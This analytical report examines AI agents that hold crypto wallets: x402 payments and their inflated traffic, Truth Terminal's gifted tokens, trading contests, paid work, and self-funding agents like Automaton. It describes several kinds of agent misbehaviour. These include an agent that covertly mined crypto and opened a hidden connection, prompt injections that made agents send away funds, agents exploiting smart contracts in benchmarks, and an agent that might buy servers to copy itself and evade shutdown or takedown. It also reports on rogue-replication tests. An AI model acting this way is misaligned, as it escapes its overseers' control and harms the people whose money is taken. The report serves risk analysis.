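The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The seller can check and submit the authorisation itself, but usually leaves both to a service called a facilitator. The USDC contract verifies the signature, moves the cent and records the one-time number so that nobody can reuse the authorisation. The facilitator pays the network's fee, so the agent needs no ether. The facilitator can't raise the price or redirect the money because the payer signs a defined amount, recipient and deadline, as Fireblocks' *x402 concepts* explains. The seller then sends the report. The whole exchange can take a few seconds.

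No human takes part in the payment, so Bob's control depends on how he set up the wallet. The agent can sign through a company's signing service or with a key stored in a file on a server. Nevermined's *x402 Smart Accounts Extension* adapts x402 to smart-contract wallets with session keys, so that an agent can also pay for subscriptions and prepaid credit. If the seller takes the money and delivers something worthless, x402 itself provides no refund. Some projects that Jin and colleagues examined had fixed payment failures by withholding the service until the payment went through, which protects only the seller.

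### How much of the traffic is real

The headline figures for x402 are large but are a poor measure of how much agents buy. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a low-cost network that Coinbase launched, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

Ling and colleagues tested for fake trading by checking whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets, which they identified mainly by tracing who had funded each one. Investigators often look for automated patterns, such as identical amounts at regular intervals, but those don't reveal fake trading here because the genuine customers are automated too.

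| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Circular: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: between linked wallets, in a group that isn't fully closed | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| To someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

In November 2025 three wallets made about 27 million payments almost entirely to themselves, then stopped within two seconds of one another. Another operator gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to the operator's main address, which sent 98 per cent of what it received back to the original funder. Faking activity costs an operator almost nothing because the facilitator pays the fees. Repeating all 136.7 million payments would cost the facilitators about $356,000.

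The internal payments aren't necessarily all fake, since a company that runs wallets for many customers may move money between them for bookkeeping. Ling and colleagues therefore estimate genuine independent spending as a range, from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount paid to services listed in x402's main catalogue by payers with no visible link to them, though hidden links are possible. The upper figure includes everything that wasn't provably circular, and the true amount is probably well below it. A statistical model classed 88 per cent of the payers in the last row of the table as behaving like manufactured traffic, although the researchers warn that such a model may mistake real agents for fake ones.

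Even a genuine payment may come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) started with $52.7 million of x402 payments on three networks since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge then looked for signs of an agent, such as small payments of varying size. A stricter test also required activity over several months and either purchases from more than one seller or an entry in a public register of agents. Between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of the remaining money passed, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. These figures may be too low, because an agent that buys the same thing at the same price every day would look like a script.

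Other estimates are much higher, and they depend heavily on what is counted. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, found $2.59 billion of payments in August 2026, but all except $317 million went through a single contract that moves USDC between blockchains. When Ling and colleagues included every USDC payment on Base that used the same kind of signed authorisation, whether or not a known x402 facilitator had handled it, their total rose from $44 million to $772 million.

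The market was still small in the summer of 2026. In data collected in early August, Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days, made by 16,892 buyers and worth $639,049 in total. They didn't try to remove artificial traffic. An agent trying to get rich by selling services to other agents through x402 would find few customers with much to spend. These figures exclude trading and gifts, which have brought some agents far more.

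### Marino and Juels on new kinds of harm

Marino and Juels argue that an agent with cryptocurrency can do harm in ways that an agent with ordinary money can't. Their argument rests on four properties of blockchains, including sovereignty, which means that no bank or government can halt a payment or freeze an account, and immutability, which means that nobody can reverse or delete a payment or contract once the network has accepted it. Together, these two properties lead to what they call autonomy, meaning that people may be unable to stop an agent from using a blockchain to do harm, or to repair the damage afterwards. Even harmless activity can be dangerous, since an agent could trade lawfully to raise money for computers that it later uses in a cyberattack.

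Pseudonymity, the use of addresses in place of names, leads to anonymity. Investigators may be unable to trace a fraud to a particular agent, or even tell that an agent rather than a human was behind it. The remaining property, trustless exchange, lets strangers rely on a smart contract to pay out when its conditions are met. Marino and Juels call the resulting danger automaticity. An agent could recruit helpers who would otherwise refuse to deal with someone they don't know, and buy computing power from honest suppliers who don't know their customer is an AI.

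In their running example, an operator tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a fraudulent investment scheme as a smart contract. The authorities may be unable to remove the contract or find the agent. Even if somebody shuts the agent down, the contract can go on taking victims' money, and the agent's offers to pay for other crimes may stay open.

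How far this applies to Bob's agent depends on his wallet and what is in it. A company or a smart-contract wallet can block a payment before it reaches the network. Hodge found that 99.6 per cent of the money moved through x402 is in USDC, which Circle can freeze, so sovereignty is weak in the currency agents use most for these payments. Marino and Juels concede that stablecoin controls, public transaction records and contracts with built-in escape hatches lessen the dangers, and that Ethereum has rolled back its history at least once.

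They also consider the objection that these are familiar crypto crimes with a new perpetrator. They answer that agents can operate at great scale, are prone to error, and may pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. Their argument is more persuasive about scale than about permanence, since cryptocurrency payments by humans are just as final.

The safeguards proposed for study begin before an agent is released. Developers would test whether an agent with a wallet tends to create scams, hide its payments or buy from illegal markets. They would also test agents without wallets, in case these can learn to use crypto on their own. Once an agent has money, its operator could cap its spending or require a human signature. Reversible transactions and kill switches in the contracts it creates would limit lasting damage. Exchanges and wallet companies would monitor known agent accounts and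 look for signs of unknown ones. Platforms that can already freeze funds could require proof of human approval, such as a biometric check on a phone, before an unusual payment goes through.

Caps and co-signatures already work, but only if the operator wants them and the agent doesn't create a new key of its own. Kill switches have the same problem, because an agent running a fraud has no reason to build one in. Monitoring is hard because a payment by an agent looks just like a payment by a script on a blockchain, which also made x402 hard to measure. Registers might help, and Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities in one that spans 26 networks, but declaring who owns an agent is voluntary, and Hodge reports that most participants don't do it. Testing before release avoids relying on the operator, but it relies on the developer and can't bind someone who later modifies a freely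 downloadable model.

### Automation and execution autonomy

A wallet automates an AI agent's payments, because the agent can pay without waiting for a human to approve. Allen and colleagues point out that it does not improve the agent's decisions or give it execution autonomy, the power to resist shutdown. Companies that sell agent wallets often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous by letting it earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues list this claim as a misconception, under the title "Automation vs. Autonomy".

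Automation doesn't require a blockchain either. Banks and card companies can let software make payments, and Marino and Juels cite products for agents from Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that blockchains have one advantage, since the network processes an agent's payment like anyone else's and is hard to censor.

This survey is mostly compatible with Marino and Juels's paper, because the two use "autonomy" for different things. Juels also edited the survey with Giulia Fanti and is one of its authors, so a flat contradiction would be surprising. Marino and Juels are concerned with payments and contracts, which can outlast the program that made them, while the survey's execution autonomy concerns the program itself. Bob may be able to delete his agent in a minute and still be unable to recall money it has already sent or remove a contract it published. The survey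 also treats criminal smart contracts as a risk worth studying.

The two texts disagree about how much the wallet matters. Marino and Juels count mere access to crypto as a dangerous capability and hold that their three kinds of harm don't arise from access to ordinary money. Allen and colleagues consider an agent unstoppable when nobody can shut it down, whether or not it has a wallet. Their view is more convincing for an agent like Bob's, whose operator controls the server and can usually get the key. Marino and Juels's concern is stronger when the operator is malicious, can't be found, or has sealed the key away from everyone including himself.

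Their best reason for worrying about the wallet itself is that an agent might use the money to gain execution autonomy. An agent that can pay for a second server could copy itself there before Bob turns off the first.

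## How AI agents attract and earn money

So far, AI agents have received gifts, benefited from tokens that people trade in their name, traded on exchanges and sold their work. Tests show that some could also steal. Reports of their wealth usually give the market value of a token, which can be hundreds of times what the agent, or the person who holds the key to its wallet, could spend. Truth Terminal, a chatbot called the first AI millionaire, is the best-known example.

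### Truth Terminal and its gifts

Truth Terminal is a language model that posts on X. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and performance artist, built it by fine-tuning Llama 70b, a freely downloadable model, through conversations with a modified Claude Opus, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. Truth Terminal grew out of Infinite Backrooms, an experiment in which two AI models talked to each other endlessly about the meaning of existence. Many of its posts promoted the "Goatse Gospel", a mock religion based on an obscene picture from the early web.

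According to the newsletter brainwormsusa, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen came across the account in 2024, when it had about 40 followers by Ayrey's estimate. He offered it a grant. According to the Daily Dot, the bot replied with a request for a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning, $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security" and a stipend for its creator. On 9 July Andreessen sent 0.866 bitcoin, then worth about $50,000. The Daily Dot couldn't tell whether the bot had any access to the wallet, but whoever had access soon moved most of the money through a series of other wallets.

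Ayrey also filtered the bot's tweets before they went out, though he maintained that they were its own, according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*.

Truth Terminal talked about launching a token but never did. In October 2024 an anonymous person created one called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can make a token on the Solana blockchain within minutes. GOAT was a memecoin, a token with no purpose beyond humor and trading. The bot endorsed it and the price rose sharply. Many people credited the AI with creating GOAT, and some with making $150 million, which was the total value of all GOAT tokens. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) corrected the story and reported Ayrey's admission that the bot was only semi-autonomous and often relied on human discretion.

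The bot's wallet held only 1.93 million GOAT, or 0.193 per cent of the one billion supply. Three accounts from that October show how the two figures rose together: a viral post reproduced by the blog amistrongeryet, Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, and the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki.

| Source | Value of all GOAT | Truth Terminal's holdings |
|---|---|---|
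| amistrongeryet | $150 million | about $300,000 in GOAT |
| Blockworks | just under $300 million | more than $500,000 in all |
| IQ.wiki | more than $400 million | more than $832,000 in all |

*The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) reports that Truth Terminal's holdings passed $1 million on 20 October. The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* attributes this to a jump in the price of Fartcoin, another memecoin that people had given the bot.

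Strangers kept sending tokens to Truth Terminal because a gift to a famous bot was cheap advertising. One unusual gift originated in a chat log in which a speaker called Tim wanted to launch a token and keep half the supply. When readers found the passage, someone promptly created the token, called SCOOP, and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal's wallet. Blockworks valued the gift at over $7 million, although it had cost far less to create.

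By January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 different memecoins with a paper value of $43 million. More than $25 million of that was in one gifted token, BORI. Ayrey could not readily sell the tokens without essentially killing the projects behind them (Vasileva, 2025, *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*).

On 21 January, Ayrey sold 15 million Fartcoin in a private deal to an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell them in a way that affected the market price. Two days later the wallet still held about 5.1 million, worth $7.4 million at $1.45 each. The tokens in the deal would have been worth almost $22 million at that price, but a buyer who accepts limits on reselling normally expects a discount. Part of the proceeds went into buying more GOAT. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*,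 Ayrey announced that a new foundation had enough money to hire a team, make grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the processors that run AI models. Most of the $43 million was out of reach, but the gifts did produce money that could be spent, including on computing power.

The bot did not control that money. Ayrey had said publicly that he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. The foundation was meant to be that entity, with a council to oversee the bot's development. Vasileva reports that lawyers were also looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill on their paper value, which suggests that the law did not already regard the bot as their owner.

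The $43 million also did not last. GOAT's market value rose above $1 billion in November 2024, but by the following spring it had fallen by more than 90%. A foundation that kept its GOAT as planned would have lost the same share of the holding's value.

### Why a token's market value overstates what its holder can sell

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. If Bob creates a billion tokens and sells one to Alice for a dollar, his project is worth a billion dollars on paper. How much a large holder could get by selling depends on how much money is available from buyers.

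Many memecoins trade through pools like Uniswap's. The usual formula keeps the product of the two amounts in the pool constant, so each token a seller adds brings in less than the one before. Someone who sells n tokens into a pool of x tokens and y dollars receives

y × n/(x + n),

before fees. Take a pool with 10 million tokens and $1 million in stablecoins. The price is 10 cents, and if a billion tokens exist, the market value is $100 million. Now suppose an admirer gives an agent 50 million of them, which is $5 million on paper. If the agent sells the lot, it gets $1 million × 50/60, or about $833,000. The price falls by 97 per cent, to less than a third of a cent, and the market value drops to about $2.8 million. No matter how many tokens the agent owns, it can't take out more than the $1 million in the pool.

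The agent would probably raise more by selling its tokens slowly than all at once. The first million would bring in about $91,000 against a paper value of $100,000, and new buyers might then push the price back up. But anyone can watch the agent's wallet on the blockchain, and other holders have good reason to sell first if they see it selling. If the token is popular because a famous bot owns it, the bot's sales may also remove people's reason to buy.

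Truth Terminal was also unusually lucky. A new token on Pump.fun trades only on that site at first, then "graduates" to an ordinary exchange pool once buyers have put in enough money. In *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"*, Kamat (2026) recalls finding that only 0.198 per cent of those launches, or about 1,650 tokens, graduated within 24 hours. A token launched for an agent will therefore probably bring in nothing.

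Even a successful token may bring the agent little money. When people buy a token on an exchange, their money goes to the seller, usually an earlier buyer. The project benefits only if it sells its own tokens or takes a fee on the trades. The toolkit ElizaOS, for example, started as an investment fund that an AI was supposed to manage. Allen and colleagues put the peak market value of its token at $2.7 billion and the most the fund ever managed at $22.9 million, less than 1% of that.

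### Trading with real money

Trading seems a more promising route to steady growth, since an agent can trade at any hour and needs no customers. The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, which the research firm Nof1 launched on 18 October 2025. Six language models each received $10,000 to trade for 17 days without human input. They used Hyperliquid to trade futures on six cryptocurrencies, and could bet on a price rise or fall, hold a position or close it. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, none of the models was fine-tuned for the task.

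Only the two Chinese models made a profit, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. Published results for the other models differ. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the balances that Nof1's founder, Jay A. Zhang, posted. *Alibaba's Qwen3-Max Wins nof1 AI Crypto Trading Challenge With 22% Gain* lists percentage gains and losses, which the last column shows in dollars.

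| Model | Balance in Zhang's list | Balance implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,920 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,330 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,470 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,730 |

The differences may come from when the balances were read or how open positions were counted. Either way, the six models together turned $60,000 into about $42,000 or $43,000.

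The contest's results don't establish that Qwen could trade and GPT-5 couldn't, because they depended on when the contest ended. According to ForkLog, DeepSeek was at one point ahead by more than $13,000. It would have had a large win if the contest had stopped that day, but it then lost nearly all of that money.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much luck could matter. Suppose a model has no skill at all and its balance typically moves 5 per cent a day, which is plausible for borrowed bets on crypto. Random daily movements grow with the square root of time, so the typical movement over 17 days is

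5% × √17 ≈ 21%.

A gain of 22 per cent or more would then happen by chance about one time in seven. If six such models traded independently, the chance that at least one would do this well is about 60 per cent. The real models all traded the same six coins, so their results weren't independent, but Qwen's gain could easily have been luck.

A convincing test of trading skill would take years. Investors often measure skill by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of safe assets, divided by the typical size of yearly swings in return. A ratio of 1 is good for a professional. Distinguishing a trader with that ratio from one with no skill takes about four years of results, at the usual standard of two standard errors. Over 17 days, only a trader with a ratio above 9 would meet that standard.

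The rankings proved unstable in the next round, Season 1.5, which ran for about two weeks and ended on 3 December 2025. Each account started with $10,000, for a total of $320,000. Grok 4.20 won. The news site AIgazine gave its return as 12.11 per cent in one article and its final balance as $14,673, a gain of 47 per cent, in another. Nof1 ran several versions of the contest at once, so the lower figure is probably an average and the higher one the result of Grok's best account. Soon after the season, Grok had $11,139, GPT-5.1 had $8,912 and Kimi K2 Thinking had $6,382. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1, the only two models to profit in the first season, were each down to about $5,950.

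Nof1 also found that small changes to a prompt's wording could alter the models' behaviour. A different prompt might therefore have produced a different winner, which is a problem for ranking models. Qwen3-Max was also the only model in the first season that Nof1 did not run at its highest reasoning setting.

All these models are now a year old, so their losses are poor evidence of what current models can do. Public contests may also miss successful agents, because people with a profitable strategy have good reason to keep it secret. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, published in an investor's newsletter called magis, makes this argument but finds the public results so far indistinguishable from chance.

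Secrecy matters more on a blockchain. Allen and colleagues describe a dilemma for trading algorithms that manage a group's money. Rivals can copy a public strategy or trade just ahead of it and take the profit, but if the strategy is private, its creator can do the same by knowing what it will buy next. Investors in an AI-run fund may therefore lose to insiders even when the AI trades well. An operator who runs an agent with only their own money avoids that conflict but still has to hide the strategy from others.

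Even a successful strategy would soon outgrow a small pool of tokens, for the same reason that Ayrey couldn't sell all his Fartcoin. The bitcoin and ether markets can absorb far more money, but professional trading firms are already looking for pricing mistakes there.

### Paid work

AI agents have become much better at work that people pay for. The Remote Labor Index measures how often their work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

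This could turn a loss into a profit for an agent that sells its services. Suppose a typical job pays $200, the computing costs $30, and the client pays only for acceptable work. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the agent loses $25 a job on average. At 41.3 per cent, it makes about $53. Projects such as Automaton depend on such a profit because their agents are meant to cover their own running costs.

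But the index measures ability, and the agents tested did not have to find clients. A freelance agent must persuade a stranger to hire it, keep its account on the freelance platform, and continue to win work despite bad reviews from the 59 per cent of clients whose jobs it fails. It must also compete with everyone who can rent the same model, including the client. If the computing costs $30, the price of the job is unlikely to stay at $200 for long. To keep the difference, the agent would need something its rivals lack, such as a good reputation or unusual data.

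There seem to be no audited accounts of what agents earn from such work, though some agents publish their own figures. One example is *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife written in an agent's name. According to the post, the agent ran on a budget of $30 a day and found one paying customer, for whom it built a bot in its second week. It would have needed a job like that every 40 hours to break even.

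According to the blog, the agent struggled to earn money because it had trouble reaching customers. One publishing site banned its account and another suspended it, neither giving a reason, and a third limited how often it could post. All its bids on a job market for AI agents failed, and it got no work from another where it advertised its services. By the end, the agent was asking readers to buy a $5 collection of essays.

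The account is only an anecdote. Nobody has checked the figures, a human may have written or edited the text, and a struggling agent makes a better appeal for donations than a profitable one. Still, the obstacles it describes are ordinary, and a wallet can't remove them. An agent with a wallet can accept payment from anyone without permission, but a freelance marketplace can still close the agent's user account.

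It's also consistent with the small amount of genuine spending researchers found on x402. A company may earn a great deal by using agents to serve its existing customers, but those customers pay the company through its normal bank account, and the agent is a tool like any other.

### Theft and unauthorised mining

In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, the Bloomberg columnist Levine (2025) joked that a superintelligent machine asked how to make money should answer "steal everyone's crypto." Smart contracts are attractive targets because their code is often public and a flaw can let a stranger withdraw the funds immediately. The same features make it easy to test how well AI agents can exploit these contracts, since researchers can copy a contract and its balance into a simulation and count how much an agent takes.

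Anthropic published such a test in December 2025. Its benchmark, SCONE-bench, contained 405 contracts that thieves had robbed in earlier years. To exclude answers the models might have learned in training, the researchers looked separately at thefts after the models' training data ended. On those contracts, agents designed attacks that would have taken about $4.6 million. Allen and colleagues point out that the agents used general-purpose models with no special training for the task.

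Humans had already found a flaw in each of those contracts. In a harder test, Anthropic ran agents on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulated takings. Running GPT-5 over the whole set cost $3,476, so the profit would have been $218. That is a better guide than the $4.6 million to what an agent could have earned at the time. Models have become much stronger and cheaper since. In February 2026 OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released another benchmark, EVMbench. On it, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 72 per cent at exploiting flaws, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-5, which is about six months older.

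Simulated takings still overstate what a thief would earn. Only the first attacker to exploit a flaw profits from it, and a contract's owners can run the same models to find and fix it first. A thief who steals an obscure token has the same trouble selling it as any other large holder. Investigators can also trace stolen funds across the blockchain, and a stablecoin issuer or a body such as Arbitrum's Security Council may freeze them. But a thief needs no reputation, customers or starting capital beyond the cost of the search, and a single large flaw could pay for thousands of failed attempts. For an unscrupulous agent or operator, theft may be the quickest way to get a large sum.

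While a research team affiliated with Alibaba was training an AI agent called ROME, security alarms revealed that the agent had tried to mine cryptocurrency, which means using computers to earn newly issued coins. It had also opened a hidden connection from inside the system to an outside computer. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* quotes the researchers' finding that no prompt included a request for either action. In response, the researchers tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training.

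Mining on rented processors usually costs more than the coins are worth, but the agent used its developers' processors and paid nothing. Marino and Juels cite the episode as early evidence of a new kind of AI harm. It shows that an agent can start looking for cryptocurrency before anyone gives it a wallet, but not that the agent wanted to be rich or had a plan for the money. Axios doesn't say how much the agent earned, and the headline's claim that it "freed itself" is too strong, because its developers caught and retrained it.

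### Who controlled the money and who profited

In most of these cases the operator had final control. Ayrey held Truth Terminal's wallet and arranged the sale of its Fartcoin, and Nof1 supplied the trading money for Alpha Arena and set its rules. The models in Alpha Arena chose their own trades, so they had far more control over daily decisions than Truth Terminal had over its treasury. But Nof1 could end the contest at any time, and none of the models could take the remaining money and continue elsewhere.

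Profits often went to someone other than the agent or its operator. People who bought GOAT early and sold it near the top made money from those who bought later, and Pump.fun and the exchanges collected fees from both. Trading contests produce fees too. Hyperliquid's standard fee for an immediate trade in late 2025 was about 0.045 per cent of the position. An agent that committed its whole balance to a position ten times as large paid about 0.9 per cent of its money to open and close it, whether the trade made or lost money. If it did that ten times a week, it had to make about 9 per cent a week before fees to break even. The agent behind samiopenlife paid its computing suppliers about $2,370 to earn $50.

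The agents' freedom to spend also let outsiders take money from them. In 2025 an attacker planted a malicious command that made AIXBT, a popular agent that comments on crypto markets, send away about $100,000 in ether. Allen and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers tampered with the context that agents built with ElizaOS relied on, causing the agents to transfer assets. A human employee might also follow a false instruction, but an agent with direct access to the money can send it before anyone can question the payment.

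Lobstar Wilde, another agent with a wallet, lost money through its own mistake rather than an attack. According to Marino and Juels, it tried to tip someone $100 in Solana's currency and instead sent tokens worth $450,000. The recipient may not have been able to sell them for nearly that much, but the agent couldn't reverse the payment. A limit on payment size, which smart-contract wallets can enforce, would have stopped the transfer.

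## How an agent could turn money into computing power and grow

An agent that earns money can pay for its own server and for each use of a language model, then spend any surplus on better tools or a second copy of itself. If the copy also earns more than it costs, the two together build up the next surplus faster.

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels by how much of this loop they can manage without a person. A level 1 agent has a sponsor who pays its costs. A level 2 agent covers its own costs but still depends on one hosting company, which can switch it off no matter how much money it has. A level 3 agent can start copies of itself with other hosts, and a level 4 agent can also rewrite its own code and methods when a platform bans it or it stops earning money. They argue that the technology for all four levels already exists, but concede little evidence that agents can support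 themselves for long.

### How Automaton works

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in February 2026, is an attempt to build the whole loop. Its code is public, and anyone can start an agent by supplying a name, a first instruction and the creator's blockchain address. The program generates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to sign in to Conway's services, so nobody has to open an account. The program then repeats a cycle in which the language model receives the agent's balance and recent history and decides what to do, the program carries out the decision, and the model receives the result.

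The agent's balance determines which model it can use. With plenty of credit, it uses the most capable models. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops nonessential tasks. When credit is critically low, it does little except look for income, and at zero it stops. In Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a blog post written in the name of an agent called Fortune Cat, the agent first cuts back at $1 and sends out distress signals below 10 cents.

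Conway describes this rule as a kind of natural selection, but it is also just prepaid billing. One drawback is that an agent short of money switches to a weaker model just when it most needs to find a customer.

An Automaton that does well can copy itself by renting a new virtual machine, sending money to a new wallet and writing instructions for the copy. The copy then runs on its own and has to cover its own costs. Every copy inherits three rules, the first of which forbids harm, fraud and theft even if the agent would otherwise have to shut down. The software stops an agent from editing these rules, but a person can delete them before starting one because anyone can modify the code.

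The agent can also edit its own code to give itself better tools and instructions, but it can't edit the language model, which it only rents. The biggest improvements come from the companies that make the models, and the agent's competitors get those on the same day.

Automaton depends on many companies, although Conway advertises it as needing no human operator. Conway Cloud supplies the server and access to models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. According to a post on the site of the crypto exchange OKX, Conway Cloud is closed source and routes all model requests through a server where Conway keeps the access keys. If Conway shut down, a standard Automaton would lose both its server and its access to models. Fortune Cat pays in USDC, so Circle could also freeze its money.

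A more capable agent could look for other suppliers. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency. One of the models on Conway's list, Kimi K2.5, is free to download, so no single company can withdraw it. But any replacement supplier can also refuse to serve the agent.

### Whether any of these agents cover their costs

Nobody appears to have published a count of Automatons that earn more than they spend. The agent Fortune Cat had $7.61 in credit after more than 230 hours. Its post lists "revenue models that actually work", with articles written for tips first, but it gives no income figure and ends by asking for tips. Fortune Cat had also started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. These were temporary workers with a limit of four hours per task, not independent copies, so their stopping doesn't show whether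 a copy could support itself.

Results from a similar platform are slightly more informative. Its maker wrote on Product Hunt, a site for launching new software, that 13 of its first 23 agents had run out of money. One had spent $11 a day on Claude Sonnet and lasted less than a week. Build or Die, which seems to be the same platform, keeps a public log of agents that have stopped, so the log leaves out any that succeeded. One agent in the log ran for 950 cycles without a customer, and another served five requests, all free.

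An agent that keeps running may not be covering its own costs. Automaton includes a command that lets an agent's creator add money at any time, so an old Automaton may be running on its creator's money. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* relays a story from X about six agents that each received $600. Five ran out of money, and the sixth, nicknamed Sami, was supposedly still supporting itself. If Sami is the agent behind samiopenlife, which had earned only $50 after spending about $2,370, somebody must have provided roughly $1,720 on top of the original $600.

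### How long the money lasts and how fast copies could multiply

Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose an agent has $10,000, spends $500 a month on servers and models, and earns $50 a month. It loses $450 a month, so it lasts

$10,000 ÷ $450 ≈ 22 months.

An agent with these costs doesn't need to be good at business to last long. A gift the size of Marc Andreessen's $50,000 to Truth Terminal would fund it for more than nine years.

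To last indefinitely, it has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry,

where E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and work that the agent has to repeat after a failure. The last item is easy to forget. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts pays for two attempts per finished job.

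An agent that stops when its balance reaches zero has to do better than break even on average. Suppose its balance rises or falls by $100 each week with equal probability. Its average loss is zero, but a run of bad weeks will eventually bankrupt it, however much it starts with. If the chance of a good week is 55 per cent, an agent with $200 in reserve still has a 67 per cent chance of eventually going broke. With $1,000 in reserve, the chance is about 13 per cent. An agent therefore needs both a profit and savings to last, and it will have no savings if it spends every spare dollar on copies of itself.

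Now suppose that the agent has found profitable work. Each copy costs $1,000 to set up and then earns $600 a month against $500 in running costs, a profit of $100. Ten copies make $1,000 a month, enough for an eleventh. If they reinvest everything, their number grows by 10 per cent a month and doubles in

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.1 ≈ 7.3 months.

Ten copies would become about 31 after one year, 98 after two and 3,000 after five. After ten years there would be more than 900,000, together making over $90 million a month from the same line of work, which is hard to believe.

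### What slows the growth

The first limit is customer demand. Suppose people spend $60,000 a month on what these agents sell. A hundred copies earning $600 each would take all of it. Growing at 10 per cent a month, ten copies become a hundred in about two years. After that, each new copy only takes business from the others. At 120 copies, each earns $500 a month, which just covers its costs.

Whether the number of copies grows from 100 to 120 depends on who owns the money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: every copy has its own wallet, all copies share one with the developer, or each has a private wallet and pays the developer a kind of tax on its surplus. A group with one wallet would earn the most, $10,000 a month in total profit, by stopping at 100 copies. Independent copies have less reason to stop, because each new one still makes a little money for itself at the expense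 of the others, and they could compete away the entire profit even without human rivals.

Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed versions to appear first because developers want to be paid. Paying them also slows growth. If the developer takes half the profit, the number of copies grows by 5 per cent a month and takes over 14 months to double.

Profit margins this thin are also very sensitive to costs. If running costs rise by 10 per cent, from $500 to $550, the profit halves, and a 20 per cent rise eliminates it. Falling costs help, and Qu and colleagues mention one model, MiniMax M2.5, that its developer says can run for about a dollar an hour. But competitors can rent the same model, so part of the saving will go to customers through lower prices.

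Hosts also close accounts. In Qu and colleagues' framework, a family of agents survives if it starts new copies faster than others take them down:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

With the invented figures, a copy needs ten months to earn the $1,000 that its replacement costs, so the family grows only if the average copy lasts longer than that. If hosts remove 5 per cent of the copies each month, monthly growth falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. If they remove 10 per cent, growth stops, and if they remove more, the family shrinks. An agent with cheaper copies or better-paid work could withstand a higher rate of removal, but hosts don't have to catch every copy to stop this kind of growth.

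### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

This arithmetic matters only if an agent can set up a working copy of itself, a possibility AI developers have worried about for some time. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a "Rogue Replication Threat Model" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that required safeguards.

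Early experiments had mixed results. Pan and colleagues found that models could already create a live, separate copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues (2025) used RepliBench, a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that splits replication into smaller tasks. Allen and colleagues report that models succeeded at many of these tasks, including starting servers with cloud providers, but fell short of replicating from start to finish. The models had particular trouble with identity checks.

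A crypto wallet lets an agent pay without going through a bank's identity check, but the hosting company may do its own check, which the agent can't avoid by paying in ether.

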